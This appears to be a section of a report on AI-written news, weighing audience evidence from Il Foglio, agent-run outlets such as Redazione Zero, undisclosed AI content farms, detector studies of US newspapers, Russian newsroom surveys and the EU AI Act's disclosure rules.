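Newsstand sales rose 60% on the first day, according to Cerasa's own tracking. He later told Reuters, in *Italian newspaper gives free rein to AI, admires its irony* (2025), that the month-long trial had boosted sales. Outsiders can't easily check this because Il Foglio does not submit its circulation to Italy's voluntary audit bureau. The Fix cites an estimate that the paper earned about €1.7 million from print sales in 2022. If it sold as much in 2025 and appeared about 300 times a year, an average issue brought in about €5,700, and a 60% rise added at most about €3,400 that day.

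The first-day figure is also weak evidence of whether readers would refuse AI-written news, because buyers got the ordinary newspaper too and could throw the supplement away. Many of the extra buyers were probably curious about the supplement because newspapers around the world were writing about it. Sales in the third or fourth week would be more informative, since the novelty had presumably worn off by then.

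When the month ended, Il Foglio replaced the daily supplement with a four-page weekly one. Cerasa called the daily "beautiful but unmanageable, too exhausting". That makes sense if he was commissioning some 25 texts a day and sending many of them back. The project was still going in the summer of 2026, when the German daily taz interviewed him about it. In August Il Foglio (2026) published an AI-written article about the interview. According to the article, Cerasa said that every text still began with a prompt from the editor, and that the experiment had led to new hires. If so, the AI edition gave the newspaper's journalists more work and replaced none of them.

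### Newsrooms that run on AI agents

Some newer outlets also give AI more of the editor's job. They use AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, such as searching for news, comparing sources and writing an article. Kahn (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* that a database by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya lists about 30 such outlets worldwide.

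Redazione Zero, an Italian general news site, comes closest of these outlets to running without people. Every morning two agents, one using Anthropic's models and the other OpenAI's, gather news separately. The system selects and writes stories according to a public charter. Other AI programs then check the articles and can block them. The publisher, a software developer named Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not read the articles before they appear. The charter forbids crime and court reporting and restricts health coverage, which are some of the subjects where a mistake could do the most harm.

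Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* that after Redazione Zero publishes an article, readers can challenge it and get a reply within 48 hours, and Salmeri decides on corrections. The outlet has published four corrections. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many articles it has published or how many people read them closely, because an outlet with few readers will receive few complaints.

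RuntimeWire, an American technology site founded in May 2026, shows what such a system can do well. Its founder, Ryan Merket, himself noticed a disclosure by OpenAI in the transcript of a security conference, judged that it was news, and gave the transcript to his agents. They compared it with official material and earlier records, and the first version of the story appeared about six minutes later. RuntimeWire published the story three hours before Wired did, although it had no one at the conference. Every article carries Merket's byline because he is responsible for it.

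At other outlets, a person or a program screens at least some drafts before publication. Moj Kraj, a Croatian site, covers more than 124 localities and produces about 100 drafts a day. A program scores them, and only 20 to 30 score well enough to publish. At Journal Métro in Montreal, the editor-in-chief is the only human employee and verifies every draft. Tucson Daily Brief in Arizona publishes routine summaries automatically, but its founder edits and fact-checks each report on a town hall meeting. He considers those drafts about 90% ready, though the remaining 10% could include an important false statement.

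All these outlets label their AI-written work, so their readers have had a chance to leave. But Abu-Fadel gives no readership figures for any of them, and the only commercial result she mentions is that Tucson Daily Brief does not yet make a profit. (Her article was drafted by AI and edited by a person.) The fact that 30 such outlets exist shows that running one has become cheap, but it is weak evidence of demand, since a developer can keep a site going for years without many readers.

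### Large audiences, hidden authors

The largest audience figure comes from Brown Brothers Media, a company that hid its use of AI. In 2025 it claimed more than 50 million page views a month across its network. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company bought established sites about subjects such as space travel, parenting and business, then filled them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month, some under the names of invented writers. The company deleted large amounts of content when the two reporters began asking questions.

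Outsiders cannot easily check a site's traffic, and the company had an obvious reason to give a high number. Even if the number is right, it counts pages opened, mostly by people who came from Google and other platforms, and does not measure how many would have stayed if they had known how the articles were written. The deletions suggest the company did not expect the business to survive exposure in its existing form, though it may have been more worried about plagiarism than about AI.

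Page views can rise even when many regular readers leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has 10,000 regular readers who each open 20 pages a month, for a total of 200,000 views. It replaces its writers with AI, and 37% of those readers leave. The rest still open 126,000 pages a month. If the site now publishes ten times as many articles and gets another 100,000 views from search engines, its total rises to 226,000, 13% more than before.

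Something similar may be happening at Quartz, an American business site. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found at least 52 articles under a single byline on 8 October 2026. An estimated 20,000 words a day works out to fewer than 400 words per article, and most of the articles are rewrites of other outlets' reporting. Quartz claimed more than a million newsletter subscribers when it changed owners in 2025, and its newsletters still seem to offer original journalism. The owner appears to have decided to spend journalists' time on subscribers rather than on visitors from search engines.

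Fortune, a business magazine, has had more success with a similar method. According to The Currency's *An AI upheaval is coming for media*, Fortune editor Nick Lichtenberg often uploads a press release or an analyst's note to an AI tool, asks for an article and then edits the result. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Fortune journalist Nick Lichtenberg sparks debate over AI-assisted journalism* (2026) reports that he has produced 600 articles since July 2025 and that his work drew 20% of Fortune's web traffic in 2025. Whether that share is impressive depends on how many articles Fortune published. If he wrote a fifth of them, his were about as popular on average as everyone else's.

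Fortune's editor-in-chief has said most of these stories are at least half Lichtenberg's own work, Lichtenberg recalled in the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*. His traffic is therefore evidence about AI drafting with human oversight. It suggests that such articles can find plenty of readers, but a fully AI-written outlet might do worse.

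Human oversight can also fail on a small scale. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) reports that the Daily Beast, an American news site, tried using AI to write 150-word news summaries, and an error got through despite safeguards.

| Outlet | Check before publication | Are readers told? | Audience figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Il Foglio AI | Editor rejects bad texts and leaves some errors in | Yes, on each article | Newsstand sales up 60% on the first day, by the editor's count |
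| Redazione Zero | AI only | Yes | – |
| Tucson Daily Brief | Founder edits town hall reports; routine summaries go out automatically | Yes | – |
| Journal Métro | Editor verifies every draft | Yes | – |
| Brown Brothers Media | Unclear | Invented writers on some articles | 50 million page views a month, by the company's count |
| Fortune (Lichtenberg's articles) | The journalist edits them | Unclear | About 20% of the site's traffic |

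### How much published news AI already writes

Many people who would refuse a fully AI-written outlet have probably read AI-written articles without knowing it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of how common such articles are. The study covered 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that only some passages looked human.

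The result depends on how often Pangram wrongly flags human writing. Its maker puts that rate at about 0.001% for news, and an independent test found 0.08%. Russell and colleagues ran it on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 newspaper articles, or about 1% of the 17,059 it actually flagged.

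In a test on 1,000 articles, a second detector, GPTZero, gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles Pangram labeled human, but to only 78.4% of those it labeled AI. Russell and colleagues think the two programs treat mixed texts differently. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who co-wrote the paper, also introduced Pangram, so the agreement between detectors and the check on old articles are more reassuring than the error rate reported by Pangram's maker.

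AI use varied widely around the overall figure of 9.1%. It was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 8% in English articles and 31% in those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Weather reports had the highest average score for AI use, at 27.7%, while articles on war and conflict had 4.3%. Publishers seem to use AI most for the kind of routine news where Swiss readers found it most acceptable.

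Someone who picked 20 articles at random from this collection would have had about a two in three chance of getting at least one that was fully AI-generated. Real readers don't choose at random, and AI use is concentrated in some newspapers, so many readers will have seen none of these articles and others a great many. One newspaper, the Argonaut, turned out to be written entirely by AI under the names of invented reporters. It fits the poll's description of a fully AI-written outlet, but its readers had no good way to find that out.

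Few newspapers tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 12 had a public policy that allowed AI, two had a policy that prohibited it, and 186 had no public policy. Sampling one article per newspaper may understate how many articles disclose AI use. Advance Publications, for example, publishes many weather reports that disclose it, but each of its newspapers could contribute only one article to the sample.

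The researchers also checked facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. That is a ratio of 8.2, but with samples this small the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about three to 20. Small newspapers with no money for writers probably have little for fact-checkers either, which may explain part of the difference. Still, errors in about two out of five articles give people a sensible reason to refuse an outlet written entirely by AI, even if they cannot tell AI writing from human writing.

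Newer counts are higher but measure different things. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a later version of Pangram labelled 188 of 1,000 American news and opinion articles as AI. The articles were published on 10 and 11 November 2026 and were used to compare detectors, so the 18.8% doesn't show that the share has doubled since 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, in which about half of online articles were mainly AI-generated, a share that had hardly changed for more than a year. Graphite counted news together with blog posts and "ten best" lists, which are much easier to mass-produce than a local newspaper.

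### AI in Russian newsrooms

None of these counts gives separate figures for the Russian press. The Russian evidence comes from asking media workers what they do, which is less reliable than examining what they publish.

In July 2026, CNews's *ИИ вошел в редакции, но не отменил фактчекинг* reported a survey by the non-profit organisation Dialog Regions and a media workshop of Russia – Land of Opportunity, a presidential platform. Of the media workers surveyed, 42% actively used AI to create content, and 93% said they carefully checked material made with it. The organisers concluded that Russian media workers were quicker than others to adopt AI and used it responsibly, though they based this favourable conclusion on respondents' descriptions of themselves.

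If the 93% refers to everyone in the survey, at least 51% of respondents claimed to check AI material without actively using AI to create content. Some may use it occasionally, some may check what colleagues or freelancers send in, and others may have answered what they would do. If the 93% refers only to AI users, it is a claim about actual work and is fairly close to the 73% of young journalists in the August survey who said they always check. "Check" could mean only a quick read, as could "human control" in the Rambler&Co poll. The American articles with errors may well have had a quick read too.

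Mukhina and Oleshko (2025), in *Прагматика искусственного интеллекта*, asked a narrower question that is easier to interpret. In April and May 2024, they surveyed 101 staff journalists and 162 freelancers, mostly in Yekaterinburg, about using AI for the routine job of rewriting other outlets' stories. Only 3% of the staff journalists had handed this work over entirely to AI, compared with 18% of the freelancers. Another 22% of the staff journalists sometimes used AI for it, 10% used it about half the time, and 62% did not use it.

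Mukhina and Oleshko say the difference arises because freelancers earn more by finishing sooner, while staff journalists need the newsroom's approval to use AI, which some state media did not give. They call the study a pilot and warn against applying its figures to the whole country. It also combined a student survey with interviews and social media polls, so the two groups may differ in more than their contracts. But it suggests that AI text can enter a newspaper through freelancers without any decision by its editor. Freelancers' clients were also asking for AI skills. In July 2024, 227 of 1,070 remote media vacancies on the job site HeadHunter, or 21%, mentioned AI tools.

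Both surveys are mainly about people who draft with AI and then take some responsibility for the result. Neither measures how often Russian outlets publish AI text without anyone reading it first. According to undated slides by HSE, 91.5% of Russian media professionals see AI as more of an opportunity than a threat for their industry. The Rambler portal's AI digest is a partial example of AI-written news for a large Russian audience, though it does not replace the outlets that reported the stories.

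### Whether readers would be told

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026.

Redazione Zero probably has to label its articles. The exception requires that a person review the text and that someone take responsibility for it. Salmeri takes responsibility, but no person reviews the articles before publication. He might argue that the charter and the automated checks amount to editorial control, which the Act mentions separately from human review. But that reading would let a publisher avoid disclosure by having one program check another, and it is hard to believe that lawmakers intended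 that. Il Foglio has a better case for the exception and could perhaps drop its labels, because Cerasa commissions every text and rejects some.

The Act's exception for text under human oversight therefore covers many of the articles that readers want labelled. In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), 24 of 34 participants wanted governments to regulate AI disclosure in news. That sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but the larger surveys in Britain and the United States also found that most people want disclosure when editors are involved. Participants in the underlying research suggested, among other designs, a single notice describing an outlet's AI policy, which would be enough for readers who want to avoid a fully AI-written outlet.

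An outlet that serves only readers in Russia would generally fall outside the EU Act. Its duties would depend on Russian law, whose current requirements are unclear from the surveys and press reports cited here. Publishers can also choose whether to label AI text, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta has done so. In the United States, the Wall Street Journal decided in August 2026 to let opinion writers use AI without requiring them to disclose it (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*). A year earlier, Russell and colleagues' detector had flagged about 5% of the newspaper's opinion articles.

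### What sales and traffic can show

Sales and traffic figures record what people did, which the Rambler&Co poll could not. But they can test the 37% only if readers know that AI wrote the outlet and can leave it without giving up anything else they want. Il Foglio's buyers knew, but they were also buying a human-written newspaper. Brown Brothers Media's visitors could leave at any time, but many did not know that AI wrote the text. Redazione Zero's readers know and can leave, but nobody has published how many people looked at the site and decided against it.

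That last group is the hardest to count, because a new outlet's audience figures include only people who accepted it. The loss would be visible only at an established outlet that replaced its writers and announced the change, and even then it would have to be compared with losses at similar outlets. If such an outlet lost 20% of its readers in a year when similar sites lost 15% because of falling search traffic, the switch to AI would explain only about five percentage points of the loss.

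A publisher with several local sites could provide that comparison fairly cheaply. It could choose half of them at random, have AI write all their articles with a clear notice on every page, and leave the other half unchanged. After six months, it could compare how many regular readers still visited each kind of site to see how many people refuse an AI-written outlet when they encounter one. By then, most people who had come out of curiosity would have left.
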